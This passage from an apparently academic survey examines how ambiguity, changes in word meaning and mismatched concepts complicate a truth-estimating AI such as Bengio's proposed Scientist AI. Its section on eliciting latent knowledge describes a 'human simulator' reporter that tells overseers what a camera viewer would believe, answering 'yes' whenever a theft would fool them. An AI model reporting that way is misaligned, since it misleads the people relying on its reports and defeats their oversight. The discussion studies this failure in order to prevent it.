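Suppose the model has learned both meanings and a user asks for the probability that Pluto is a planet. If the model gives the geologists' meaning a probability of 0.6, the formula that weighs readings gives

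0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

As with the Flat Earth Society's sentence, the number reflects only uncertainty about the reading. If the model based its 0.6 on the share of texts, the answer would be the proportion of writers who call Pluto a planet.

The system therefore has to pick a meaning or report both. It can pick one when the context is clear, for example when the user is checking an exam answer against the official definition. Otherwise, it could report that Pluto is almost certainly a planet₁ and almost certainly not a planet₂, and explain the two terms. But when the question is whether someone broke a law or a contract, listing both meanings isn't enough, because the user needs to know which one the court will apply.

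### Evidence from human labels and language models

Researchers who build datasets often ask several people to label the same text, for example as offensive or not, and keep the majority's label. Barbara Plank (2022) argued in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that the remaining labels are not all errors, because more than one label can be reasonable. Some of the disagreement comes from what people take the label to mean. For example, two people can understand a joke the same way but disagree about whether "offensive" covers it.

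*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human labelers and found that the models disagreed more with one another on texts that divided people. On the more reliable datasets, the models' average agreement with a held-out human labeler was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. The paper attributes much of this pattern to ambiguity in the texts or the labeling instructions, though texts that are merely difficult could produce a similar one.

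Written definitions can still leave disagreements about how to apply a word. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three leading models labeled real chatbot conversations using the same detailed document of definitions, and 191 disagreements remained. The researchers checked a random sample by hand and judged most of the cases truly ambiguous. Each model had relied on a different rule in the document. For example, one rule counted any slur, while another made an exception for educational uses.

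Other studies tested whether models can predict human disagreement, which a latent-truth model would need to do to explain its records. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that predicting the majority's label is a different task from predicting how people will divide. Sampling a model's answer repeatedly worked better for the majority label, but asking for the whole distribution worked better for disagreement. In *Bridging the Gap* (2025), models used to predict the separate labels did poorly at capturing how people disagreed.

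In *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements*, Allen and Groth (2025) looked for verbal disputes between language models and Wikidata, a public database of facts. They gave nine models 250 database entries, each with a matching Wikipedia summary, and asked whether each entry was true. The models rejected about 25% of the entries on average. A separate model then read their reasons and classed about 40% of all rejections as disagreements over meaning. For example, one model denied that chocolate is made from sugar, reasoning that sugar is an added ingredient rather than a primary one. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and no human checked the classifications, so the 40% is only a rough estimate.

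Newer models still often give one account when sources give two. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, collected 402 real conflicts between web sources, and a model classed 175 of them as differences in scope or definition. The researchers told 32 models to report every value they remembered if reputable sources disagreed. On questions about scope or definition, the models gave both accounts an average of 30.5% of the time.

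Some of these conflicts disappear once someone draws the right distinction. Sources give both 26 and 27 August 1910 as Mother Teresa's date of birth. Of the 32 models, 18 gave both dates, typically explaining that she was baptised on the 27th. None of the 32 gave both 1974 and 1976 as the year Grameen Bank was founded.

Across all types of conflict, models were more likely to give both accounts when more documents supported the less common one. A model that learns this way may miss what a word means in a small field only because few people have written about it.

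Verbal disputes are even harder to find when everyone seems to agree. In *Illusion of Alignment*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a manager who tells an engineer to "learn Torch". The manager means an old Lua program, but the engineer studies the modern PyTorch, and neither notices the difference. Participants in 18 real meetings confirmed 116 hidden disagreements, of which 18.1% were about what a term meant.

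Liu and colleagues had models write multiple-choice questions for each participant to answer separately, so that different answers would reveal a disagreement. This method is much like Chalmers's test, because a question about which program to study doesn't depend on the word "Torch". In artificial dialogues with simulated participants, GPT-5.4 found 61.5% of the disagreements over meaning and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 41.2%.

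When GPT-5.4 looked for ambiguous words first, its overall score, which combines how many disagreements it found with how many of its questions were useful, fell from 49.5% to 9.7%. It often wrote answer options so broad that both participants' meanings fit the same one. When the researchers instead showed it each participant's private goals, assumptions and thoughts, its score rose to 84.4%. It had mostly been missing context that the participants never put into words.

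## When words change meaning over time

Writers from different centuries can use one word in different ways, just as the present-day geologists and astronomers who disagree about Pluto do. A latent-truth world model trained on old books would have to account for all these uses. What a word applies to can change over time, and so can the theory people use to explain those things.

People applied the word "lightning" to the same flashes before and after eighteenth-century experiments showed that lightning is electrical, so a model can treat a medieval report of lightning as evidence about what we call lightning. By contrast, Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Evaluator* that "moon" once referred mainly to the Earth's satellite and later came to cover the satellites of other planets. A medieval author who wrote that there is only one moon was therefore not denying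 that Jupiter has satellites.

### Planets and diabetes

Textbooks from 1990 list nine planets, while those from 2010 list eight. In 2006, the International Astronomical Union (IAU) adopted a definition of "planet" that excludes Pluto. According to its resolution (IAU, 2006), recent discoveries led astronomers to "create a new definition". They had learned that Pluto has many neighbors, but this disqualified it only once the IAU voted for the new definition. An IAU draft from eight days before the vote would have given the solar system 12 planets, including Pluto and Ceres, on essentially the same facts. Both sets of textbooks were right, given what "planet" meant when they were published.

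The meaning of a diagnosis can also change. Doctors often test for diabetes by measuring blood glucose after a fast. In 1997 an expert committee of the American Diabetes Association lowered the threshold for this test from 140 to 126 milligrams per deciliter. Suppose a patient measured 130 in both 1995 and 1998. A doctor correctly applying the criteria of the time would have written "no diabetes" in 1995 and "diabetes" in 1998.

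However, the committee had a medical reason for the change, since the old threshold missed many people whom another standard test identified as diabetic. If "diabetes" names an underlying disease that the threshold only helps to detect, the 1995 doctor may have been wrong about the patient despite following the rules. If the word just means meeting the current criteria, the doctor was right. People use the word in both ways, so a model can't infer from the new threshold alone whether the committee corrected a mistake or changed the word's meaning.

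### Newton's "mass"

Sometimes a theory changes so much that it becomes unclear what a word used to apply to. Isaac Newton held that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and that its mass is the same however fast it moves. In Einstein's special relativity, these two principles pick out different quantities. Proper mass, *m*₀, doesn't depend on speed. Relativistic mass, *m*, gives the momentum when multiplied by the velocity, but it grows with the speed *v*:

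*m* = *m*₀ / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

Here *c* is the speed of light. At 60% of that speed, a body's relativistic mass is 1.25 times its proper mass.

The philosopher Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that neither quantity is a better candidate for what Newton meant, since each satisfies one principle and violates the other, and that there is therefore no fact about which one he referred to. In the words of the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Newtonian word "partially refers to both". A Newtonian sentence is true if it is true of both quantities and false if it is false of both. "The Sun has more mass than the Earth" is true of both, so it is true. "A body's mass does not depend on its speed" is neither true nor false, because it is true of only one.

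A statement-variable can only be true or false, so it cannot represent this third outcome. If the model gave each reading a probability of 0.5, it would be expressing uncertainty about which quantity Newton meant, but Field claims there is nothing to be uncertain about.

Thomas Kuhn went further and claimed that "mass" changed its reference. *Meaning spaces* recounts his argument that the laws we get from Einstein's theory at low speeds are not Newton's laws, even though they look the same. If Newton's "mass" refers to something else, a model could not simply use what Newton wrote about mass as evidence about what we call mass.

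The usual reply is that a word can keep its reference while the theory around it changes. On Putnam's account, people who knew no chemistry were already talking about H₂O when they said "water". Newton likewise dealt with the same planets and pendulums as we do, whatever he believed about them. There is also a technical argument that Newton referred to proper mass. Multiplying proper mass by relativity's four-dimensional version of velocity gives the four-dimensional version of momentum, and with these versions proper mass satisfies both of Newton's principles. But this requires us to update "velocity" and "momentum", and someone who agrees with Field could say it only moves the choice to those words.

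A weaker reply may be enough for a model. Schurz (2011), in *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth*, considers an old theory and its replacement that both succeed in some domain. Under natural conditions, the terms responsible for the old theory's success correspond to terms in the new one within that domain. At the Earth's orbital speed of about 30 kilometers per second, the two kinds of mass differ by only five parts in a billion. A model could therefore use nearly all of Newton's results without deciding which mass he meant, and separate the two readings only for questions about very fast objects.

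### Measuring drift

Researchers look for changes in meaning by comparing the contexts in which people use a word. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, represented each word as a vector, a list of numbers that summarizes which other words appear near it. They built separate vectors for each decade, using up to two centuries of text in four languages. The axes of these vectors are arbitrary, so a word's numbers can differ between decades even if its use hasn't changed. To correct for this, they rotated each decade's vectors to match the next decade's as closely as possible:

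R = the Q that minimizes ‖Q W(*t*) − W(*t*+1)‖

W(*t*) contains all the vectors for decade *t*, and Q can be any rotation or reflection. The distance that remains between a word's old and new vectors measures how much its use has changed.

On the largest English collection, the best method got the direction of all 28 known shifts right. For example, "broadcast" moved away from scattering seed and toward radio. The method was less reliable at finding changes by itself. Of the ten words it ranked as having changed most between the 1900s and the 1990s, seven had changed meaning. Another method flagged "male", which had kept its meaning but begun to appear in discussions of gender equality.

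Hamilton and colleagues also proposed two laws: common words change more slowly, and words with many senses change faster. According to the survey *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018), later experiments found the same patterns in control conditions, which suggests that the method itself may produce them.

*SemEval-2020 Task 1* (Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues, 2020) was the first shared test of methods for detecting changes in word meaning. It used about 100,000 human judgments of how words were used in two periods. In an example with "cell", the earlier sample has 12 uses meaning a chamber and 18 meaning the biological unit. The later sample has 4 uses meaning a chamber, 11 meaning the biological unit and 18 meaning a phone. The word has gained a sense, and its degree of change is about 0.60 on a scale from 0 (the same mix of senses) to 1 (no shared senses).

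In 2020, the best system was right 68.7% of the time, averaged over four languages, when judging whether a word had gained or lost a sense. Always answering "no change" scored 57.6%. When systems ranked words by how much their meanings had changed, the best correlation with the human ranking was 0.527, where 1 would be perfect.

Newer methods use language models to represent each use of a word in its sentence. In *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) matched each early use of a word with a similar late one and averaged the distances between the two uses in each pair. With a model trained to judge whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, their best version reached an average correlation of 0.694 over seven languages, compared with 0.635 and 0.643 for two standard measures.

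These tests use words that researchers chose in advance. In *Current Semantic-change Quantification Methods Struggle with Discovery in the Wild*, Umarova, Lee and Kim (2025) let several methods search a much larger vocabulary and had people check the 15 words that each ranked highest. On the English SemEval texts, between 73% and 93% of these words had changed meaning. On unfiltered posts from a Liverpool football forum, only 20% to 53% had. The study left out proper names, which often caused false alarms. For example, "Torres" began to appear in new contexts when the footballer Fernando Torres left Liverpool for Chelsea, but it still referred to the same man.

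For a model that judges truth, missing a change in meaning is the more serious error. Lowering the fasting glucose threshold for diabetes from 140 to 126 mg/dL would hardly affect which words appear near "diabetes", but it changes whether some patients have the disease by definition. Phan-Tat and colleagues criticize the SemEval test for treating change mainly as the gain, loss or redistribution of separate senses, which can miss gradual shifts. Comparing only two periods also hides when a change began. A high score on such a test therefore doesn't show that a model will apply an old word correctly.

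### Whose meaning a question uses

Suppose a user asks whether the patient who measured 130 had diabetes in 1995. The answer is yes by today's criteria but no by those of 1995. If the user means the underlying disease, the answer depends on what the best later theory implies about this patient. A historian judging the doctor's decision wants the 1995 meaning. A researcher comparing rates of diabetes across decades needs one meaning throughout.

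The asker's meaning is the sensible default, because it is the asker's question. But the model needs the source's meaning to interpret the evidence. If a 1995 record contains only the words "no diabetes", the model should infer that the patient's fasting glucose was probably below 140, but not necessarily below 126. If 3% of patients with such a record were at 126 or above, the probability that this patient had diabetes by today's fasting test is 0.03. A model that ignored the change in definition would answer close to 0.

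The Scientist AI would have the information to separate a word's older and newer meanings, since every communication act carries a timestamp. But Requirement 4.6 gives the same words the same latent variable whatever their date, and Bengio and colleagues count records from different times among the evidence that anchors its meaning. That helps with a claim like "copper conducts electricity", which meant the same in 1900 as it does now, but it pushes the model to combine the older and newer criteria for "diabetes" into one.

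One remedy is to date each use, so that "planet" in 1990 and "planet" in 2010 become different variables. If each new meaning takes 30 bits to describe, as in the earlier examples, a separate meaning for each of 200 years takes 6,000 bits, and evidence from one year no longer helps with the next. A single change of meaning takes only 30 bits, plus about 8 to specify which of the 200 years it happened in. But the date doesn't determine what a writer meant. Many geologists kept their own meaning of "planet" after 2006, and a reprinted textbook can keep its old definitions under a new date.

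Users could instead put the definition in the question, for example by asking about planets "as the IAU defined them in 2006". This works well for diabetes, where the criterion is a number. But most words have no official definition, and an official one may not fit new questions. The 2006 definition requires a planet to orbit the Sun, so taken literally, it means no other star has planets. The definition also needs interpretation, and the IAU planned a separate process to decide which borderline objects are dwarf planets.

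A third option is to defer to future experts, by asking what astronomers will say once they know more. This suits words like "water", because people have long let scientists correct them about what counts as water. But future experts may change what a word means as well as learn new facts. If someone had asked on 16 August 2006 how many planets there were, and deferred to the astronomers of the following week, the model would have had to forecast a vote on the definition of "planet". Some related votes were close; the astronomers rejected a proposal about the term "plutonian objects" by 186 to 183. The user would learn only what people were going to say, even if the model forecast such votes perfectly.

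A better question is what experts would conclude if they knew more but still used the word as the asker does. This removes the vote, but it doesn't help when present usage doesn't settle the answer. For example, Field's problem returns if we ask what Newton would have said about relativity if he had still used "mass" in the same way.

### Retraining and stored questions

People may want to store a question and put it to each new version of a model. Bengio and colleagues allow later observations to be added to the dataset for a new training run. Each run then has its own fixed posterior, but they don't require comparing what a sentence means in one run with what it means in the next. They mention "residual semantic drift" and argue that it is dangerous only if it is coordinated toward harm. Even drift that isn't dangerous in this sense could mislead someone who compares the answers over time.

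The formula that weighs readings shows how an answer can change while the world stays the same. Write *w*ᵣ for the probability that the sentence expresses reading *r*, *p*ᵣ for the probability that *r* holds, and *w*′ᵣ and *p*′ᵣ for the same quantities after retraining. Then

**new answer − old answer = Σᵣ *w*′ᵣ (*p*′ᵣ − *p*ᵣ) + Σᵣ (*w*′ᵣ − *w*ᵣ) *p*ᵣ**

The first sum is the part of the change in the answer due to new conclusions about the world, and the second is the part due to language. Suppose a model trained on text up to 2005 gives the "round body" reading of "planet" a probability of 0.95, and a version trained in 2010 gives it 0.4. Both are certain that Pluto is round and that it hasn't cleared its orbit. The answer to "Pluto is a planet" falls from 0.95 to 0.4, and the first sum is zero, so the whole change is due to language.

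The Predictor doesn't output these weights, but users can apply Chalmers's elimination test by having both versions judge descriptions of Pluto's shape and surroundings that avoid the word "planet". If both give the same answers about the descriptions but different answers about whether Pluto is a planet, the language has probably changed. If their answers about the descriptions differ too, the model has learned something or the facts have changed, and putting a date in each description helps to distinguish these two cases.

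Often both parts change at once. Suppose the estimated share of adults with diabetes rises from 5% to 7% after the threshold drops to 126. Developers would not have known in advance to store a question about 126, so they should keep the old model and ask it afterwards. If the old model estimates that 6.2% of adults were already at 126 or above, the new definition accounts for 1.2 percentage points of the rise, and the other 0.8 comes from a new estimate of people's blood glucose.

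The descriptions can also change meaning, so it is safer to use several and to prefer measured quantities. Both versions must also be able to interpret the descriptions. A model trained only on text from before 1905 might be unable to represent the difference between proper and relativistic mass, however carefully someone described it.

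## When the model's concepts do not match human concepts

A model may lack some of its users' concepts, and it may predict well using concepts for which people have no words. An ontology mismatch is a difference between the concepts a model uses to predict and those people use to ask questions. This mismatch can make even an unambiguous question hard to answer, because no single variable in the model corresponds to the question.

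### Is the diamond still there?

In the standard example, from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), an AI controls a vault that protects a diamond. Its predictor takes the current camera footage and a proposed series of actions, and outputs what the camera will show afterwards. The AI chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. But the footage would look just as good if a thief replaced the diamond with a convincing fake.

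To predict the footage, the predictor may have had to infer that a theft would happen, so the owners want to ask it, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They add a second output to the network, the reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to know the answer.

Suppose a person thinks about the diamond with a single variable, its location, which can be "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The predictor instead has a variable for every point (*x*, *y*, *z*) in space, whose value is whatever is at that point. The reporter can search the points for the diamond, then look up which of the person's three locations contains it. Christiano and colleagues call a reporter that works this way a direct translator.

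This translation is easy because the predictor already represents diamonds. If it represented only atoms, the reporter would also need rules to identify which arrangements of carbon atoms count as a diamond and which of those diamonds belongs to the owners.

A different reporter could predict what a person watching the footage would believe and give that as its answer. This "human simulator" agrees with the direct translator on every training case that people judge correctly, but it answers "yes" whenever a theft would fool the viewer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

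Training that favors simplicity may not favor the direct translator when the predictor is large. The translator only has to define human concepts in terms of the predictor's variables, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But the translator can grow with the predictor, whereas the simulator's size depends only on people. If the simulator took 10 million parameters and the translator took one parameter for every 1,000 in the predictor (both invented figures), the translator would be larger than the simulator once the predictor passed 10 billion parameters.

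Christiano and colleagues also admit that they cannot say precisely what the translating functions should do, or even why they should exist. Their rough idea is that the person's model and the predictor's model both make good predictions because each corresponds to reality somehow. A translation would go from the predictor's variables to reality, and from there to the person's variables.

They describe several kinds of mismatch. An AI might think in terms of atoms instead of solid objects, but they consider such a deep difference about physics unlikely. An AI might also predict society using principles that don't involve what individual people believe or want. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which the AI's variables are neither more detailed nor more general than ours and have no short explanation.

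Sometimes it is unclear how the human concept itself applies. Suppose someone slowly swaps the diamond's atoms for new carbon atoms over many years. A predictor could track every atom without settling whether the original diamond is still there. Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside and ask only for correct answers to clear ones, such as when someone quickly swaps the diamond for a fake.

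### Carrying a definition from an old model to a new one

A mismatch can also arise when an AI replaces its own model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an AI with the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The AI then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, so it needs to translate its goal. A question stored for later versions of a model would need the same kind of translation.

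De Blanc considers an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares.

To translate between the two models, de Blanc looks for a function from new squares to old ones, and another in the opposite direction. A good pair should pass a test: translate a position into the old model, make a move there, translate the result back, and get nearly what the new model predicts for the same move. The test also runs the other way, and both models should predict similar observations. A simple search program found this translation:

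| Square in the new model | Square in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The goal still makes sense after translation, because the right end translates to the right end. The question "Is the agent in the second square?" translates less well. If the agent is in the middle of the five squares, the translated answer is about 0.5, even though the agent's position is certain, so exploring the corridor further wouldn't help. As in Field's account of Newton's "mass", the old concept fits two candidates, and there may be no fact about which is right.

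Even a concept that translates perfectly can give bad predictions when combined with the old model. Suppose the agent is in the middle square and moves right, which takes it to square 4. In the old model, it starts in square 2 or 3 with about equal probability, so it ends in square 3 or at the right end. Translating back gives the correct square a probability of only 0.36 and the right end a probability of 0.50, even though the agent cannot reach the right end in one step.

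de Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for large models.

### When a coarse description is faithful

Causal abstraction, a theory of when a coarse causal model is faithful to a more detailed one, makes a stricter version of this test precise. Beckers and Halpern (2019) developed one version of the theory in *Abstracting Causal Models*. The theory uses interventions, written do(X = *x*), which set a variable X to a value *x* from outside.

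Let D be the detailed model and C the coarse one. A function τ summarizes each state of D as a state of C, and a function ω does the same for interventions. The coarse model is faithful if, for every intervention *i* that we care about,

**τ(D after *i*) = C after ω(*i*)**

Making a change in the detailed model and then summarizing the result must give the same answer as summarizing the change and then making it in the coarse model. Mathematicians call this property commutativity.

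For example, suppose a diamond can be in six positions. Positions 1 to 4 are inside the vault, with the pedestal at position 2, and positions 5 and 6 are outside. The coarse model records only whether the diamond is inside the vault and whether an alarm sounds. The table shows three interventions with two kinds of alarm.

| Intervention | Coarse version | Alarm that detects a diamond outside | Alarm that detects an empty pedestal |
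|---|---|---|---|
| do(position = 2) | do(inside) | silent | silent |
| do(position = 3) | do(inside) | silent | sounds |
| do(position = 5) | do(outside) | sounds | sounds |

With the first alarm, the coarse model is faithful because every position inside the vault leaves the alarm silent. With the alarm on the pedestal, positions 2 and 3 have different effects but the same coarse description, "inside". No rule for do(inside) can be right for both positions, so the coarse model needs a different concept, "on the pedestal".

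A concept can therefore be good enough for one purpose and not for another. The question "Would the alarm sound if the diamond were inside the vault?" is clear for the first alarm but incomplete for the second.

The commuting condition can check a proposed translation, but it is too easy to satisfy if the translation can be as complicated as we like. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any neural network would then count as implementing any algorithm. They also perfectly matched an algorithm for a language task to networks with random weights, which could not do the task. This resembles Putnam's argument about swapping what words refer to, and the reply is similar. The translation has to be reasonably simple, but the commuting condition doesn't specify how simple.

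### Concepts that any good model must contain

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a translation is guaranteed to exist, whatever variables the other model uses. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, whose models make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, such as the detailed states of two separate parts of a container of gas. Each person's model has a latent variable, Λ, that explains why X₁ and X₂ are related.

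The explanation has to be complete. Once we know the latent variable, X₁ must give no further information about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

This is mediation. The other condition is redundancy, which requires that we can work out the latent variable from either observable alone:

Λ = *f*₁(X₁) = *f*₂(X₂)

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium comes close to being one. We can estimate it precisely from either part of the gas, and once we know it, the details of one part give us almost no further information about the other.

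Wentworth and Lorell prove that Bob's variable is guaranteed to determine Alice's, whatever complete explanation Bob uses, if and only if Alice's variable is a natural latent. The proof is short:

1. Suppose Alice's variable is natural, and fix the value of Bob's. X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so *f*₁(X₁) and *f*₂(X₂) are too. But those two are always equal, and independent quantities can only always be equal if neither varies. Bob's variable therefore determines Alice's.
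2. Now suppose the guarantee holds. Bob could have used X₁ itself as the latent variable, since knowing X₁ leaves nothing more for it to tell us about X₂. So X₁ must determine Alice's variable. The same argument works for X₂, which gives redundancy.

Step 1 uses only the redundancy of Alice's variable, so a user's concept can be translated even if it explains nothing, as long as each observable determines it.

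The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and every bias was equally likely beforehand. We want to know whether the first batch was mostly heads. The second batch nearly always gives the same answer, leaving an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits. By the theorem, any variable that fully explains the link between the batches leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the answer, even if it is an AI's variable that looks nothing like "bias".

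The guarantee does not cover the diamond. Let X₁ be the camera footage and X₂ the reading from a scale under the pedestal. If a thief might leave a fake with the same appearance and weight, neither observation determines whether the real diamond is there, so redundancy fails in the case where the owners most need an answer. The predictor might still represent the theft in a way that someone could translate, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

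Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂ and on what to predict about them, although they can disagree about everything else. Many pairs of observables have no natural latent that carries any information. The theorem guarantees only that a translating function exists, and that function might be very hard to find or compute. Wentworth and Lorell accept that people would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

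Researchers can also look for stochastic natural latents, a looser kind that the observables need not determine. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggests searching a dataset for three variables, each of which fully explains the relationship between the other two. The original proof of the theorem in its title contained an error, but a computer-checked proof followed in August 2026. The theorem guarantees that if a stochastic latent exists with some total error, a stricter, deterministic one exists whose error is at most a fixed multiple of that amount. The multiple was 1,771 at first and later fell to 96. Even with a multiple of 96, an error of 0.01 bits could become 0.96 bits, which is nearly as much uncertainty as a yes-or-no variable can have. Numerical tests suggest that the true multiple is closer to 2.

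### Naming the variables in words

The Scientist AI's latent variables have natural-language names from the start, so its designers hope to avoid a separate translation step. "The diamond is on the pedestal" would be a variable, and if the system used a theft to explain some footage, people could read the statement about the theft.

A model can use a familiar word for a concept that differs from the human one. Christiano and colleagues consider a strategy in which people adopt whatever changes to their own model of the world most improve its predictions. The best model, they note, might drop variables such as "diamond", or keep them but change their meaning. They consider the second outcome just as bad, and possibly worse if nobody notices. Naming the variables in English prevents only the first outcome, so the Scientist AI has to rely on semantic anchoring to prevent the second.

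Bengio has suggested also testing whether the latent variables' meanings match an ordinary language model's interpretation of them. This should catch a variable whose meaning has drifted far from normal usage. It would be less useful in situations that people have never written about, where the ordinary model's interpretation might be wrong too.

Bengio and colleagues concede that their design does not fully solve the problem. The Predictor is still a neural network, and it may contain beliefs that nobody can express as statements and that the Explainer therefore never proposes. When the Predictor answers without the Explainer, there are no intermediate statements to read.

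According to Bengio, with enough data and computation, users should be able to trust an answer that a claim is definitely true or definitely false, but the system might answer "unknown" even when it could have deduced the answer. A probability of 0.5 for "The diamond is on the pedestal" would therefore not show that the network lacked the information. Bengio argues that being able to trust only the definite answers is enough for safety if a guardrail blocks an action whenever the system can't confidently rule out harm. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know where the diamond is.

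Statements can also be in mathematics or code, so a concept with no English name might still have a definition the system could use. But the formal version of the Predictor accepts only queries up to a fixed length, and a definition a million lines of code long would mean little to the person asking.

Even when every concept has a name, the model has to combine several levels of description. Bengio and colleagues expect theories such as physics and chemistry to coexist in one causal model, because limited data and computation can leave several theories competitive. A claim about the diamond and a claim about its carbon atoms should then agree. But their framework has no special way to represent variables linked by definition. They note that it can't distinguish a model in which an object's mass in kilograms causes its mass in pounds from one in which the causation runs the other way.

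In the vault example, the effect of an intervention depends on the direction of causation. Suppose the model treats the diamond's position as the cause of "The diamond is inside the vault". An intervention that makes this statement true cuts the statement's link to the position and leaves the position unchanged. The model could then represent the diamond as "inside the vault" at position 5, which is outside the vault. If the model instead treated the statement as the cause of the position, the same intervention would move the diamond. Bengio and colleagues expect to need better mathematics for handling such constraints and abstractions, but leave that for later work.

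### Do models and people divide up the world in similar ways?

How serious this problem is depends on how much the model's concepts differ from human ones. Wentworth and Lorell argue that concepts often converge in practice. For instance, babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things the word might refer to.

Early language models also formed some recognizable categories. *Asking without Telling* (2020) studied two such models, BERT and ELMo, by training classifiers on yes-or-no questions and having them sort the examples into subclasses that nobody had labeled. Some subclasses matched existing distinctions, such as whether a name referred to a person. Others, such as a division between large and small numbers, were not in the standard labels.

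*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a much broader claim, that different neural networks are converging on a shared representation of reality. The researchers gave pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then checked whether both kinds of model treated the same items as similar. More capable language models matched the vision models better. But the best scores were only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the researchers left open whether that was a strong match.

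Later tests have partly supported the hypothesis. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated between the internal representations of different text models without any matched examples. But Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because of their size. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, though the models still tended to agree about which items were close neighbors.

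Agreement about neighbors doesn't guarantee that a model makes the distinction a question depends on. For example, a real diamond and a good fake would be close neighbors in almost any model. These studies also mostly compare models with one another, and two models could share a concept that people lack.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compared models with people, using psychologists' classic data on how people sort 1,049 items into 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. The models' groupings matched the human categories well above chance, but only weakly reflected people's judgments of how typical each item is of its category, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. The models' groupings were also more efficient than people's, by a measure that balances simplicity against lost detail.

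That last result raises a difficulty for the Scientist AI, because semantic anchoring relies on compression to favor human meanings. If human categories are not the most efficient, pressure to compress could lead a model to use different ones. This effect might be weaker for a model that must also explain millions of sentences in which people use human categories, but Shani and colleagues studied ordinary language models and did not test this.

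People can sometimes learn a model's concepts instead. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess concepts in the AI system AlphaZero that were missing from human games (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025). They showed four top grandmasters AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated these concepts. All four then did better on new positions of the same kind, although the concepts had no names. The researchers had kept only concepts that another AI could learn from examples, so AlphaZero may well have others that are much harder to teach.

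## Ambiguous and underspecified questions

Even when a model has all of its users' concepts, their questions can be unclear. An ambiguous sentence has several definite readings. An underspecified one leaves out a detail that the answer depends on. For example, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, consider the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. No word in the question has a second meaning, but the asker hasn't said which film. Other questions leave out a time or a place. (Vagueness is a separate problem, since a word like "tall" can have a single meaning with blurred edges.)

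Ambiguity can come from a word, from the structure of a sentence, or from scope, which is the part of the sentence that a word like "not" or "many" applies to. These examples come from a collection by Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*:

| Source | Sentence | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| Word | John and Anna are married. | Each has a spouse, or they are married to each other. |
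| Structure | There will be more interesting seminars. | There will be more seminars that are interesting, or the seminars will be more interesting. |
| Scope | The novel has not been banned in many schools. | Many schools have not banned it, or it is false that many schools have banned it. |

"The novel has not been banned in many schools" can mean that many schools have not banned it or that not many schools have. Suppose 300 of 1,000 schools have banned it. The first reading is true, because 700 schools have not banned it, and the second is false, because 300 is also many. Someone who knows every fact about the schools still can't say whether the sentence is true without choosing a reading.

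The formula that weighs readings also applies when a claim leaves out details. "Sterling Holloway voiced the snake" doesn't name a film, so its possible readings are versions of the claim that each name one.

### What semantic coverage requires

For ambiguous or underspecified questions, Bengio and colleagues rely on semantic coverage, which requires a Predictor to treat the asker's intended meaning as possible and to reflect any uncertainty about it in the answer. Under their Definition 4.5, the Predictor may "confidently exclude" the intended meaning only if the data "deductively warrant it".

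Semantic coverage is one of three conditions in their definition of an accurate Predictor. The Predictor must also approach the posterior and rarely give confident answers when the posterior is not confident. It could meet those two conditions and still mislead the user if the posterior rested on a misreading of the question.

The word "deductively" makes the requirement strict, because strong evidence against a reading is not enough to exclude it. But the definition sets no number for "confidently", so it's unclear how much weight an unlikely reading should keep.

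A confident answer doesn't always mean that the Predictor has excluded a reading. If a claim is true on every reading, the right answer is close to 1 whatever the weights. To find the weights, a tester can also query an unambiguous rewrite of each reading. With two readings, A and B, the weight on A is

*w*_A = (*q* − *p*_B) / (*p*_A − *p*_B)

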